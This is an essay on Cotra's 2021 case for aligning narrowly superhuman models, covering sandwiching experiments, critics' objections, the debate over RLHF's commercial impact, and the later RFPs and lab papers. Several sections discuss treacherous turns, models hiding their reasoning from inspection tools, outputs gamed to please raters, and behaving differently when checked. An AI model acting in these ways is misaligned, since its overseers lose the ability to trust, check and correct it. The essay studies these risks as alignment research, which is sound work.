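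Go is unsuitable as an alignment problem, but it is good for testing tools that look inside models. AlphaGo Zero has certainly learned things about the game that people haven't, and players can try out in real games whatever they think they have learned from it.

### Three ways it might reduce risk

Cotra argued that engineers make progress by building prototypes and improving them. If many people worked on making current models as helpful as possible, they might run into serious problems early, while there was still time to study them and models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. One such problem is a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training and later acts against its overseers. The post also gave three more specific ways the work could lower the long-term risk.

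The first was practical know-how. Cotra thought that a successful way of aligning advanced AI would very likely involve learning from people, and probably also using AI to improve their judgments. Its success might depend on small details, such as how to choose and train the raters, how to phrase the questions, how to combine the answers, and whether researchers can get good feedback on demand. Details like these took up much of the summarising team's time.

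Another benefit would be better assistants. If people learned to make full use of each generation of models on fuzzy tasks, they would have better forecasts, policy advice and research help, including help with alignment research, when the next generation arrived. People with goals that are hard to measure, such as scientific understanding, would also be at less of a disadvantage against those who only want clicks or money.

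Finally, the work might help to find or confirm a long-term solution. Experiments could test ideas from conceptual research, and might also lead to a solution themselves. Cotra thought there might be no method that would work in the worst cases conceptual researchers imagined, but that one might work given how models actually generalise.

Cotra expected all of these things to happen to some extent anyway, and mainly hoped to speed them up. She guessed that confirming long-term solutions would account for a third to three quarters of the value. The case for practical know-how seems the most secure because it needs the fewest assumptions. Researchers would learn something about running a feedback project even if their method did not work for more capable models.

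### Work for many people

Cotra also liked the proposal because many people could work on it. Conceptual research was often unclear, and it was hard to make progress without a particular kind of taste. Mainstream machine-learning safety could be very technical, and newcomers might struggle to find the parts that mattered most for long-term risk. Aligning existing models would mostly require engineering, common sense and dealing with contractors. One experienced researcher could choose the problems and direct a larger group. Cotra thought that a strong software engineer might retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing.

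The supply of projects would grow with the industry, because every new model and ability would provide more fuzzy tasks to work on. Cotra thought the field could absorb a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%. Funders and other researchers should also find it easier to judge whether an experiment had made progress than to judge conceptual work, which would help junior researchers find good mentors.

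Few organisations offered such jobs in 2021, and Cotra saw this as a big bottleneck. She therefore asked people to consider starting a project of this kind if they were university researchers who could fine-tune an open model, or senior researchers at technology companies who could choose their own projects. She asked everyone else to suggest better project ideas and to raise objections, especially if they thought the work would do harm or that people's time would be better used on something else.

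## What did critics say was wrong with the proposal?

Cotra showed other researchers a draft before publishing it. In the draft, she guessed that most people at MIRI thought this kind of work very unpromising or even harmful. Two MIRI researchers, Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper on inner alignment, commented on it at the start of March 2021. Yudkowsky thought the guess unfair. He wrote that if a proposal looked as good as the summarising experiment and Open Philanthropy didn't fund it, he would start writing to other funders, and MIRI might even pay for it.

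Cotra replied that the comments were far more positive than she had expected. The published post described Yudkowsky's view as "cautious relative optimism" and Hubinger's as broadly similar. So some of the most pessimistic people in the field wanted work like this done. They disagreed with Cotra mainly about how to describe the problem and how much a successful experiment would prove.

### Answers that only look good

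Wentworth thought that getting GPT-3 to give its best health advice was a very good example of an outer alignment problem. But he expected any project that judged its success entirely by human ratings to fail, because people often can't tell whether an output is good. For example, someone who asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator presumably also wants a design that nobody can turn into a bomb. If they don't think of this danger, their rating won't reflect it.

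Wentworth also thought that these projects would produce the most impressive demonstrations, because the training would have optimised their outputs to please people, including investors and engineers. Cotra agreed that outputs which merely look good were a major problem, but thought machine-learning researchers would be more impressed by a team that turned weak feedback into strong feedback. Wentworth answered that looking impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, so if nobody solved this one, all the impressive results would come from people who had avoided it.

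Sandwiching deals with this directly because experts check the results at the end. Wentworth found it the most promising part of the post, but gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve it "in a domain-generalizable way without major conceptual progress" on outer alignment. He still thought the experiments were likely to be valuable, since failed attempts might lead to some of that progress. Cotra accepted that he might be right about the need for new ideas, and hoped people would find them while working on particular sandwiching problems.

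It is hard to say exactly what would prove the prediction wrong. If a method closed 70% of the gap in three subjects, readers would disagree about whether that was a general solution. They could also disagree about whether the idea behind it was major conceptual progress or good engineering.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried instead that the problem would be too easy, because someone could simply fine-tune GPT-3 on expert medical advice. Or they could train it to predict each piece of advice along with a score for its quality, then ask for advice with a high score. Cotra replied that imitation would not be enough where the model could do better than the people it learned from. Steiner thought a model might learn what makes some advice better and go slightly beyond its best examples. This is plausible, but it doesn't solve a sandwiching problem, because experts would be supplying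 the advice or the scores.

### The lawyer and the business owner

Cotra thought so few people had worked on the problem that nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. Wentworth thought there was already plenty of evidence, because people have faced similar problems for centuries. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what they want but doesn't know the law, while their lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The owner is like the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment, and the lawyer is like GPT-3. The goal is to match the contract that an owner with legal expertise would write, and Wentworth expected the two to fall far short of it.

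Wentworth had seen the same thing happen between product designers and engineers, and between mortgage salesmen and their customers. Even when the salesman meant well, a customer who understood mortgages would probably get a better mortgage than one who didn't.

Rohin Shah suggested giving the non-expert more time. An owner who could spend a year studying the relevant law might do as well as the expert. This is impractical in ordinary life, but Christiano had proposed a training method, iterated amplification, that might achieve something similar with AI. Wentworth objected that iterated amplification adds people rather than giving one person more time. In the idealised version, a person answers a question with the help of assistants, who have assistants of their own, and so on, so nobody thinks for long even though the total amount of thinking may be enormous.

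Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. The hope was that a huge team of copies of the business owner, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ of them (about 10³⁰), could write a contract as good as the expert's. Nobody could assemble such a team, so the plan was to train AI systems to approximate what it would do. Christiano confirmed this and added, "We don't know if all will go well." Wentworth thought it made more sense to say that the team might be as capable as an expert, but he saw no reason for it to resemble one person thinking for a long time.

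That difference matters for a contract, because someone who studies law for a year gradually learns how one clause affects another, while an assistant who works on one small question sees only what the others pass on. Choosing where to live, which is Cotra's example, is much easier to divide into small questions.

The analogy is a good reason to doubt that sandwiching will be easy, but it has limits. Business owners pay by the hour, so they often stop when a contract seems good enough. They can't retrain their lawyer, consult a thousand copies of the lawyer, or practise on contracts that an expert has already marked. Most still get a much better contract than they could write alone. Their experience supports Wentworth's doubts about a full solution but also suggests that a partial one is possible.

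How easily people can check a model's work may depend on the subject. One commenter pointed out that checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. If a model proposes a room-temperature superconductor, for example, it would be hard for the proposal to look right to people but not work. The commenter was more worried about biology and especially about social problems. Contracts are also hard to check, because a flaw may stay hidden until the parties have a dispute years later.

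### Not knowing what the model is thinking

Yudkowsky thought the main problem was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking or how to change that. It had learned a lot about medicine, but people didn't know where in the network this knowledge was, or how to make the model use it instead of something else it had learned. Training on ratings only influences the model from outside. If AI systems were still this opaque when they surpassed people, Yudkowsky wrote, "we are all immediately dead." He was more hopeful about methods that would find the knowledge inside the network and make the model use it.

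Hubinger agreed, and thought the most valuable research direction in standard machine learning was understanding language models from the inside. Cotra was interested but didn't know what such projects should look like. Existing tools reminded her of neuroscience, and she doubted they would work when a model used concepts people didn't have. Researchers might instead train models to answer questions about their own thinking, but they would have to find out whether the answers were true, which is the same problem the vault example was meant to illustrate.

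Yudkowsky also warned that about 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well, so he wanted a call for research to describe the problem precisely and leave the method open. Cotra revised the draft to leave the method more open.

He was most cautious about the claim that methods that worked in sandwiching would probably keep working once a model was better than every expert. He named several conditions that might hold in the experiment and fail later, in the ways listed in the second column of this table.

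| Condition during the experiment | How it could fail later |
|---|---|
| People with more expertise can check the results | The model is better than all of them |
| The model can't understand human psychology in detail | It learns what will persuade its judges |
| Training applies only a little optimisation | Stronger optimisation finds weaknesses in the method |
| The model faces the same kinds of situation in training and testing | A powerful model's own actions change the situations it faces |
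| The model doesn't expect better-informed people to check its answers | It behaves differently when it expects a check |

Yudkowsky added that researchers should not try too many times, since a bad method may eventually pass by luck. He wanted anyone who ran a successful experiment to list about five such conditions, in case journalists announced that somebody had solved alignment.

This objection is right, but it barely weakens Cotra's claim, which was only that the methods would keep working when models became slightly better than the best people. The first condition fails at exactly that point, but the others might not. The second deserves the most attention, because training on human feedback rewards a model for producing what its judges like. One commenter worried that Cotra's projects would push AI systems to build detailed models of people, which could make it easier to manipulate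 them. Yudkowsky would have preferred a system very good at engineering and poor at understanding people. Cotra added a footnote agreeing that this could be really good, but it is hard to see how a system could learn to give advice or write stories without learning a lot about people.

Yudkowsky also dismissed Cotra's hope that the work might uncover a single clean method for aligning systems at every level of ability. He thought such a method might exist, but that nobody would find it in time. As evidence, he noted that researchers had taken decades to replace the sigmoid function, a small formula used throughout neural networks, with the simpler ReLU.

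One reader replied that ideas like this arrive unpredictably, so even if one takes decades on average and there are only years left, there is still a 10–20% chance of having it in time. For example, if the average wait is 50 years and the chance is the same every year, the chance of finding the idea within ten years is 1 − e^(−10/50), or about 18%. Another reader thought a clean method would need several ideas. If it needs two independent ideas, each this hard to find, the chance falls to about 3%. This makes the hope for a single clean method look fairly weak, but Cotra had other reasons for the work.

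### Is honesty a better target?

Hubinger wanted models to share all the information they have, and he would much rather have someone try to make GPT-3 truthful than good at medical advice. He thought a team working on honesty would avoid the product engineering that worried him, and could try many techniques quickly and learn more about alignment in general. He compared this with Go, where researchers learn a lot about AI from a general approach but very little from a program full of tricks specific to the game.

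Cotra replied that people told to make a model honest would mostly correct errors that were already easy to notice. She wanted them to work on cases where the model could add something to what people knew. She also thought honesty was too narrow a description of some projects, such as getting people who can't code to train a model that can. Hubinger hadn't considered her first point and said it made him more convinced of the proposal, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering. They agreed that the summarising experiment was a good example of what they both wanted, so much of the disagreement was about which slogan would attract the right work.

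Cotra's worry was reasonable. TruthfulQA, published later that year, mostly tested for mistakes that a person with internet access could avoid. That is useful, but it doesn't show how to supervise a model that knows more than we do. But the slogan evidently didn't prevent researchers from taking on the harder problem, since research on eliciting latent knowledge also started from honesty and dealt directly with questions that people can't answer.

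A related suggestion was to test an existing long-term plan, such as Christiano's. Cotra thought too few people understood his plan well enough to design good experiments, and that the plan might change a lot in a year or two. Christiano also wanted an argument in advance that a method would be safe, which she suspected was impossible. Hubinger agreed that it probably was, but both thought people would learn a lot from trying.

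David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thought the post undervalued small models built to study a single phenomenon. Researchers could build a toy model with hidden information and try to extract that information, at much lower cost. Cotra preferred to practise on something as close as possible to the real problem, partly because a solution might depend on how large models actually behave. Krueger replied that the two approaches complement each other. Many things vary at once in a large experiment, so a good result is weaker evidence that the intended idea caused it. This is a fair point about sandwiching, where better answers could come from the aids, practice, or simply spending longer on each question.

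### Could it help with a treacherous turn?

A model that behaved well while planning a treacherous turn could pass a sandwiching experiment perfectly, because the experts would find nothing wrong with its answers. Cotra raised this objection in the post and accepted it as a weakness of her suggested projects.

Cotra replied that most other alignment research didn't address the problem either. Only some conceptual work was looking for a solution, and nobody yet knew whether it would succeed. She also expected models to show milder forms of such behaviour first, which researchers with experience of large models could look for and study. She thought a significant part of the total risk came from more ordinary failures, where this work would be more useful.

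Cotra had noted that one could consider all approaches doomed if they didn't address treachery directly. Yudkowsky commented, "Doomed, I tell you! Doomed!" He did think that some knowledge of a system's thoughts would provide warnings, at least until the system could hide both its thoughts and its intention to hide them. But he feared that competing developers would continue despite the warnings. Hubinger thought it would already be too late once a model was trying to fool the tools for inspecting its thoughts. He wanted developers to use the tools during training so that they never produced such a model.

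Shah suggested selecting models that get the right answer for the right reason. Cotra worried that training a model to score well on the tools for checking its reasons would make those tools less reliable. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable because the training algorithm is much less clever than a deceptive model would be.

One commenter thought the work would be fairly safe if people did it soon. A model that only gives good advice should be simpler than one that also plans to betray its users, so there should be a generation of models that are useful but not yet capable of betrayal. Demski replied that nobody had proved this. He pointed to a formal argument that assumes the fastest way to solve certain tasks is to search for a good strategy by machine learning, and that for one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive strategy. It follows that for some task, even the smallest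 circuit that solves it will be deceptive. The argument shows that small size doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how likely a deceptive model is in practice.

In 2022 Cotra argued that fairly naive methods of training and safety would probably lead to a full-blown AI takeover. A reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching, since the training she warned about resembled some of her own suggestions. She replied, "I'm still fairly optimistic about sandwiching." She said she had deliberately considered naive methods in the new essay. She thought more careful methods, which use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, might make a significant difference, and that researchers could test them by sandwiching.

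The objection still stands, because sandwiching can show whether giving people help makes them better judges, but not whether a model will behave the same way when nobody is judging it. Researchers would need a separate test for that, even if every sandwiching experiment succeeded.

### When experts want something different

Steiner also pointed out that two groups may disagree because they have different values, and neither is mistaken. Suppose that most Mechanical Turk workers oppose abortion and most of the chosen experts support abortion rights. If the workers successfully train a model to reproduce the experts' answers, it will say things most of them reject. Steiner did not think anyone should call this alignment, and was therefore pessimistic about sandwiching for moral questions.

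Cotra thought the important question was how hard it was for the people judging an answer to tell what was going on, and did not think that moral advice obviously needed different methods from medical advice. Steiner replied that doctors mostly agree on what good medical advice is, but if you ask three moral experts, "you'll get 4 opinions." People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they cared more about strangers, and these have few parallels in medicine.

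Wentworth thought that Steiner was worried about the wrong values. In Wentworth's view, most human values are so obvious that nobody calls them moral questions, such as not wanting a machine to flood a room to fill a cauldron. If an advanced AI system were stuck on how much money a person should give to charity, most of the alignment problem would already be solved. Wentworth also thought that aligning an AI system with one person chosen at random would probably turn out reasonably well, and would at least avert nearly all the risk of extinction. Steiner agreed that such a system would be a good sign, but noted that training a language model to discuss morality would not by itself produce one.

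Even if Wentworth is right about which values matter most, the disagreement can still spoil an experiment. In an invented example, non-experts without help choose the same answer as experts on 60 of 100 questions. The aids then teach them everything relevant that the experts know, but the two groups still want different things on 15 questions. They now agree on 85, so the share of the gap closed is (85 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.625. This result suggests that more than a third of the problem remains, even though the aids worked perfectly.

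In medicine, too, a doctor and a patient may agree about a treatment's side effects and its chance of extending the patient's life, but disagree about whether it is worth having. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing questions of fact, or by asking about the likely outcomes and leaving the final choice to the person affected. The objection is a strong reason not to treat the experts' answers as correct when the question is mainly about values.

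### Was it too close to building products?

Cotra expected readers to suspect that the proposal was just ordinary product development, since companies also want useful models. She answered that a company would be willing to make its model bigger, choose the easiest profitable task, use any shortcut that worked and hire the best labellers it could find. Her rules for projects and the design of sandwiching ruled out all four.

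Cotra also thought the market was neglecting this work. She guessed that all projects using human demonstrations and feedback together spent at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that little of this went into helping people supervise models that surpassed them. Her guess for other alignment research was tens of millions. She thought it reasonably likely that no similar paper would have appeared for another year or so if Christiano had not led the summarising experiment. Yudkowsky strongly agreed with this part of the draft.

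One commenter worried about the jobs, prestige and recognition from the wider field that Cotra had listed as advantages of the experiments. The commenter thought these would lead newcomers to choose experiments over conceptual research, and that they might gradually lose sight of the problem they were supposed to solve. The commenter also thought alignment was more like nuclear engineering than like fields where people can safely build prototypes and see what happens. The commenter saw this as a reason to limit the experiments, but still expected careful ones to be very useful.

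The more serious worry was that good demonstrations would attract money to AI in general. Cotra estimated that the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about a hundred times as much as on the kind of work she proposed. An extra dollar for this work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same percentage as it sped up this work.

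Cotra thought it possible but unlikely that the work would greatly increase investment in AI, since investors were already excited about it. She thought the work might even draw some money away from making models larger. She was also not convinced that faster progress would be bad overall. She still took the concern seriously, mostly out of respect for others, because an exciting demonstration can persuade investors more easily than an essay.

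Ben Pace, who featured the post on LessWrong, wasn't persuaded by Cotra's calculation. He thought that people worried about AI risk had previously had a hundred times more influence than their numbers would suggest. If so, the leverage the calculation required was not especially high. The calculation also assumes that a 1% increase in this kind of alignment work matters as much as a 1% increase in AI investment, which may be wrong in either direction. It is also a poor guide to rare, very influential results, which may do most of the harm even if the average project does almost none.

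### Did RLHF hasten commercial AI?

The argument became much less hypothetical in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and they could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that it is hard to study the failures of a simple method before anyone has made it work, and that more ambitious approaches use many of the same parts. He didn't think RLHF was very important commercially yet, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more important.

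Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is just over three days.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed at least half of this to RLHF. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was easy for the public to use, and that people had not realised how good language models already were. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

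Habryka and Christiano then found that they had been using different totals for AI investment. Habryka estimated that worldwide investment was $200–500 billion for 2023, which made $10 billion only 2–5% of the total. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into advanced AI and might intensify the race between companies. If RLHF accounted for half of the effect, its share of Habryka's estimate would be four to eight weeks.

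There were several attempts to separate RLHF from everything else:

- **Two similar models.** OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. But the earlier model had also learned from human ratings, and the two may have differed in other ways.
- **Microsoft's Bing chatbot.** Early in 2023 it often behaved erratically. Habryka, relying on Gwern's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, thought this showed that a chatbot without it was not commercially viable. Another commenter blamed poor training, since even text-davinci-002 did not repeat itself as badly.
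- **ChatGPT's interface.** One researcher noted that a GPT-3.5 model that followed instructions was already available to developers and had not taken off in the same way. This suggests that the free chat page mattered a great deal, but not that RLHF was unimportant, because people might have stopped using a less reliable chatbot.

*What just happened?*, a more recent essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes a broader case against Christiano's assessment. It notes that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The essay assumes OpenAI had already fine-tuned the larger model on examples, but in reporting the result, OpenAI just calls it GPT-3. If it was the original model, the comparison shows that some kind of fine-tuning helps a lot, which Christiano did not deny.

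The summarising experiment is a better comparison. In it, a small model trained with RLHF did clearly better than a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate Reddit summaries, which counts against the idea that imitation works nearly as well. But the Reddit summaries were often mediocre, and Christiano was talking about good conversations, so the experiment doesn't settle the question either.

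*What just happened?* is more convincing on the claim that somebody else would have done the work anyway. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that could search the web. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, had argued that looking things up would make models more honest, which helped attract several researchers who cared about alignment. Many of the people who might have built a similar product elsewhere were also motivated by alignment, and told themselves that their competitors would do the work anyway. If they had all stopped, replacing them might have taken longer.

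The line between aligning models and making them bigger was also less clear than Cotra's rules required. Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. So alignment research had become a reason to build larger models. According to the essay, Christiano opposed that strategy within OpenAI, though its author was not certain of this.

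Christiano also defended RLHF by arguing that if people avoided it, they would underestimate what AI systems could do, and progress would be more sudden when they found out. *What just happened?* replies that doing something earlier usually gives people more time to build on it. Christiano's argument can also justify speeding up almost anything, as long as people assume that something else will slow progress later. This is a good criticism of the general argument, though sudden progress does follow some delays.

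Another commenter argued that if RLHF was bound to happen, Christiano's work made no difference, and if it wasn't, the work did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, also matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but timing matters for the harms as well as the benefits. If researchers take credit for having RLHF a year earlier, they should also count the extra year of commercial use as a possible harm.

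Half of $10 billion is $5 billion, so Habryka's figures would put the leverage above Cotra's threshold of a hundred if the research cost less than $50 million, which seems likely for a small team. Christiano would count most of that investment as arriving slightly earlier, not as new money, in which case the true figure could be far lower. The evidence isn't good enough to choose between these estimates with much confidence, but it shows that the leverage Cotra thought unlikely in 2021 was a real possibility.

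Sandwiching is a less obvious route to a product than RLHF was, because it does without expert labellers, whom a company could simply hire. But experts are expensive, so if researchers found a way for non-experts to train a model just as well, companies would have a strong incentive to use it. This defence therefore becomes weaker the better sandwiching works.

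## How quickly did labs, funders and universities take the ideas up?

Judging by dates alone, uptake was fairly quick. For most of the ideas that alignment researchers proposed on the forums in 2020 and 2021, a matching paper or report came out within a year and a half, and Cotra's employer offered funding for such work within eight months. But a paper can follow a post without being influenced by it, and labs had started some of the most important work before the posts appeared.

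### The delays

The table shows the number of months between each informal proposal and the first matching formal work. Two entries are new here. Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals in October 2021, and Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, published the first sandwiching paper with colleagues at Anthropic in November 2022.

| Informal proposal | Date | First formal match | Date | Months | Visible link |
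|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same question to GPT-3 under a clever and a stupid character | July 2020 | Buggy-prompt experiment in the Codex paper | July 2021 | 12 | Shared participant (Barnes) |
| Separate alignment from capability (Wentworth) | July 2020 | Definition in the Codex paper | July 2021 | 12 | None visible |
| Find out whether GPT-3's answers are honest (Demski) | July 2020 | *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | December 2021 | 17 | Shared source (Christiano's 2020 essay) |
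| Make honesty the target (Hubinger, Evans) | March 2021 | TruthfulQA | September 2021 | 6 | Shared author (Evans) |
| Do more work on aligning existing models (Cotra) | March 2021 | Open Philanthropy's request | October 2021 | 7 | Same author, and funding |
| Sandwiching (Cotra) | March 2021 | Bowman's paper | November 2022 | 20 | Citation |
| Measure obvious misalignment (Barnes) | July–October 2021 | McKenzie's paper on inverse scaling | June 2023 | 20–23 | None visible |

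Barnes's call has a range because it builds on the Codex paper of July 2021, and Open Philanthropy linked to it that October.

Choosing the first match involves some judgment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is a theoretical report. If we require an experiment on Demski's question, the first match is the probe that Collin Burns and colleagues published in December 2022, and the delay is 29 months. For sandwiching, the delay shrinks to 13 months if we count an April 2022 paper on debate from Bowman's group. The median is 12 months, but I wouldn't read much into it with only seven rows and choices like these.

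The last column matters more, and only one row has a citation as its main link. In three others, the link is a person who took part in the forum discussion and then worked on the paper or the funding. Such overlaps are expected in a small field, and they make influence hard to measure. If someone posts an idea and later publishes a paper on it, the post may have drawn helpful comments, or it may just have been an early sign of work they would have done anyway.

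### Open Philanthropy's request for proposals

Cotra (2021) began *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* by warning that Open Philanthropy was not seeking grant applications on the topic and was very uncertain whether to prioritise it. One reader found this puzzling, since learning from human feedback already seemed a standard approach to alignment. Cotra replied in the comments that Open Philanthropy did not yet know how pushing for more of this work compared with other uses of its time and money. She also doubted that the approach was standard, because people worried about long-term risk had put significantly more time and money into the three older genres of research. She thought nobody had published any work on narrowly superhuman models if the term meant models that beat their evaluators, and not just the people who wrote their examples.

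Less than eight months later, Open Philanthropy was asking for applications. abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, dates the request to 28 October. Under Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, anyone could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years, for work in one of four directions:

- **Measuring and forecasting risks**, such as models that exploit flaws in their reward, and working out how these risks change as models improve.
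- **Techniques for enhancing human feedback**, for tasks where good feedback would otherwise be too difficult, slow or expensive.
- **Interpretability**, meaning an understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks.
- **Truthful and honest AI**, meaning systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe, while still doing well on standard benchmarks.

Open Philanthropy set an application deadline of 10 January 2022, then extended it by a week. Applicants had to describe their project in two to five pages and explain how a good outcome would help prevent a specific kind of failure. One such failure was the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well throughout training so that people will deploy it, and can then pursue other goals. Cotra had admitted that her own projects did not target this failure.

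Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for fine-tuning OpenAI's larger models through the API. By the end of 2021, outsiders with a grant could run Demski's fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3, which they had no way to do in the summer of 2020.

Cotra wrote the direction on human feedback, *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, herself. She asked how people who don't know economics or computer science could train a model to explain those subjects accurately, and how people who don't know a foreign language could train a model to translate it. Both problems come almost unchanged from the sandwiching examples in her post. So do several of the aids she suggested, including ways of splitting a hard judgment into easier ones and helper models that point out flaws in another model's statements. She was especially interested in projects where non-experts evaluate legal or medical advice, programming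 or physics.

Some of the ideas were new. In one, the model acts in a virtual world that evaluators can only partly see. In another, a model learns partly from human ratings and partly from a measured outcome, such as the money it makes in a negotiation, when lying would increase that measure and raters can't reliably catch it. Researchers could also train a model on judgments that people made after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then test whether it predicts what they would say after five hours. The expert here is the same person given more time, much as a commenter on her post had suggested.

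But Cotra did not use the word "sandwiching" or require the whole experiment. Applicants did not have to keep experts out of the training or compare their results with those of a model trained by experts. A team could have qualified by showing that helper models improved non-experts' ratings, without measuring how much of the gap with experts remained. This probably made suitable projects easier to find but their results harder to compare.

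The direction on measurement, *Measuring and forecasting risks*, drew on Barnes's ideas. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley wrote it with her input. It asked for measurements of "intent misalignment", defined much as in the Codex paper, and linked to Barnes's call. Steinhardt's examples of evidence included an image model that draws better pictures when the prompt mentions a well-known graphics engine, and a language model that does worse when the user writes in a dialect. He did not count a model's improvement on a set of questions after fine-tuning on that same set as evidence of misalignment, whereas Barnes had thought it sometimes could be if the fine-tuning was slight enough.

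Steinhardt also proposed something close to sandwiching without naming it. A model supervised by rushed online workers might learn to produce bad outputs that a more careful supervisor would easily catch. He wanted to know how much more careful supervisors need to become as models grow. A slightly more attentive supervisor might be able to steer a much more powerful model, or the returns to extra care might be much worse. He promised to value null results, such as a study of deception that found none.

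Open Philanthropy certainly funded some work of this kind. It recommended $463,693 over 18 months to the Fund for Alignment Research, a non-profit it had already supported in October 2021, for projects led by Ethan Perez on misalignment in language models. That is about $26,000 a month, which would have paid for a small team. The amount and length fit the limits of the request, but the grant notice does not attribute the grant to it, so it is safer to treat the grant as evidence of the funder's interest than as a result of the request.

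### What the labs published

DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) came out on 26 March, three weeks after Cotra's post. It contains no experiments. Kenton and colleagues argued that alignment researchers had concentrated on systems that act in the physical world or in games and paid too little attention to systems that only produce language. They listed ways such a system could go wrong, including deception, manipulation, harmful content and exploiting a badly chosen objective. They traced these failures to flaws in the training data or training process, and to situations unlike those in training. Like the Codex team a few months later, they avoided the question of what a network intends, and they defined deception without requiring intent.

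Three weeks is too short a time to write a paper like that, so it can't be a response to Cotra. It suggests instead that people at DeepMind were already thinking along similar lines, as she had said.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) that December. The team wanted to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and use it to test alignment methods. They started with one of the simplest methods available, which was to put 14 example conversations with a polite, well-informed assistant in front of whatever the user typed. This improved the models' behaviour, with little loss of performance on other tasks in the larger models, which had up to 52 billion parameters.

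The prompt took up a lot of the model's limited input, so the team also fine-tuned a copy to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gave with it. Wentworth and Maxwell had argued about whether GPT-3's dependence on clever prompts was a deep problem or a detail of the API. This result partly settles the argument, because the dependence was mostly a detail when the aim was to make a model behave like a polite assistant.

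Askell and colleagues then compared two ways of training a model to tell good outputs from bad ones. When outputs ranged from poor to excellent, models trained to rank them did much better than models trained only to imitate good ones, and the advantage grew with model size. Ranking helped little when outputs were simply right or wrong. This is some evidence against Christiano's later view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, but the comparison tested how well models recognise good answers, and the result might differ for models that write them.

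Cotra thanked Jared Kaplan, a senior author of the Anthropic paper, among others, for comments on a draft of her post. The draft may have influenced him, or she may have asked for his comments because he was already interested.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the summarising experiment's method to nearly anything a user might ask for. The team used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors and took many of its prompts from API customers. GPT-3 first learned to imitate the contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's outputs instead of comparing two. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 6-billion-parameter reward model got far more data than it would have from one pair per prompt.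 The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 further prompts.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only text the user supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, its answers were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but its scores on bias tests did not improve.

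Training the largest model on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The training made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this loss by also training the model on ordinary text prediction at the same time.

InstructGPT passes all four of Cotra's rough tests. OpenAI fine-tuned an existing large model, didn't make it bigger, relied on people's judgments, and got something useful. But OpenAI did not go beyond what its contractors could evaluate. They had no special help with questions they didn't understand, and no experts checked afterwards whether the answers they liked were right.

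OpenAI was clearly trying to get GPT-3 to follow instructions before Cotra published her post, so the paper's appearance a year later, in March 2022, does not show that the lab took up her ideas quickly. When OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API on 27 January 2022, it said they had been in beta for more than a year. Customers had therefore been using some version of them at least five weeks before the post, though the early versions may not have used the full method. This fits with a comment under the post from someone at OpenAI, who called it "similar to what we're doing at OpenAI" and mainly credited Christiano's influence.

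### A standard of truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) took a different approach to Demski's question about honesty. It defined an honest system as one that only says things it believes, and a truthful system as one that only says things that are true. Enforcing truthfulness only requires checking statements against the world, whereas enforcing honesty requires finding out what the system believes, which nobody knew how to do for GPT-3.

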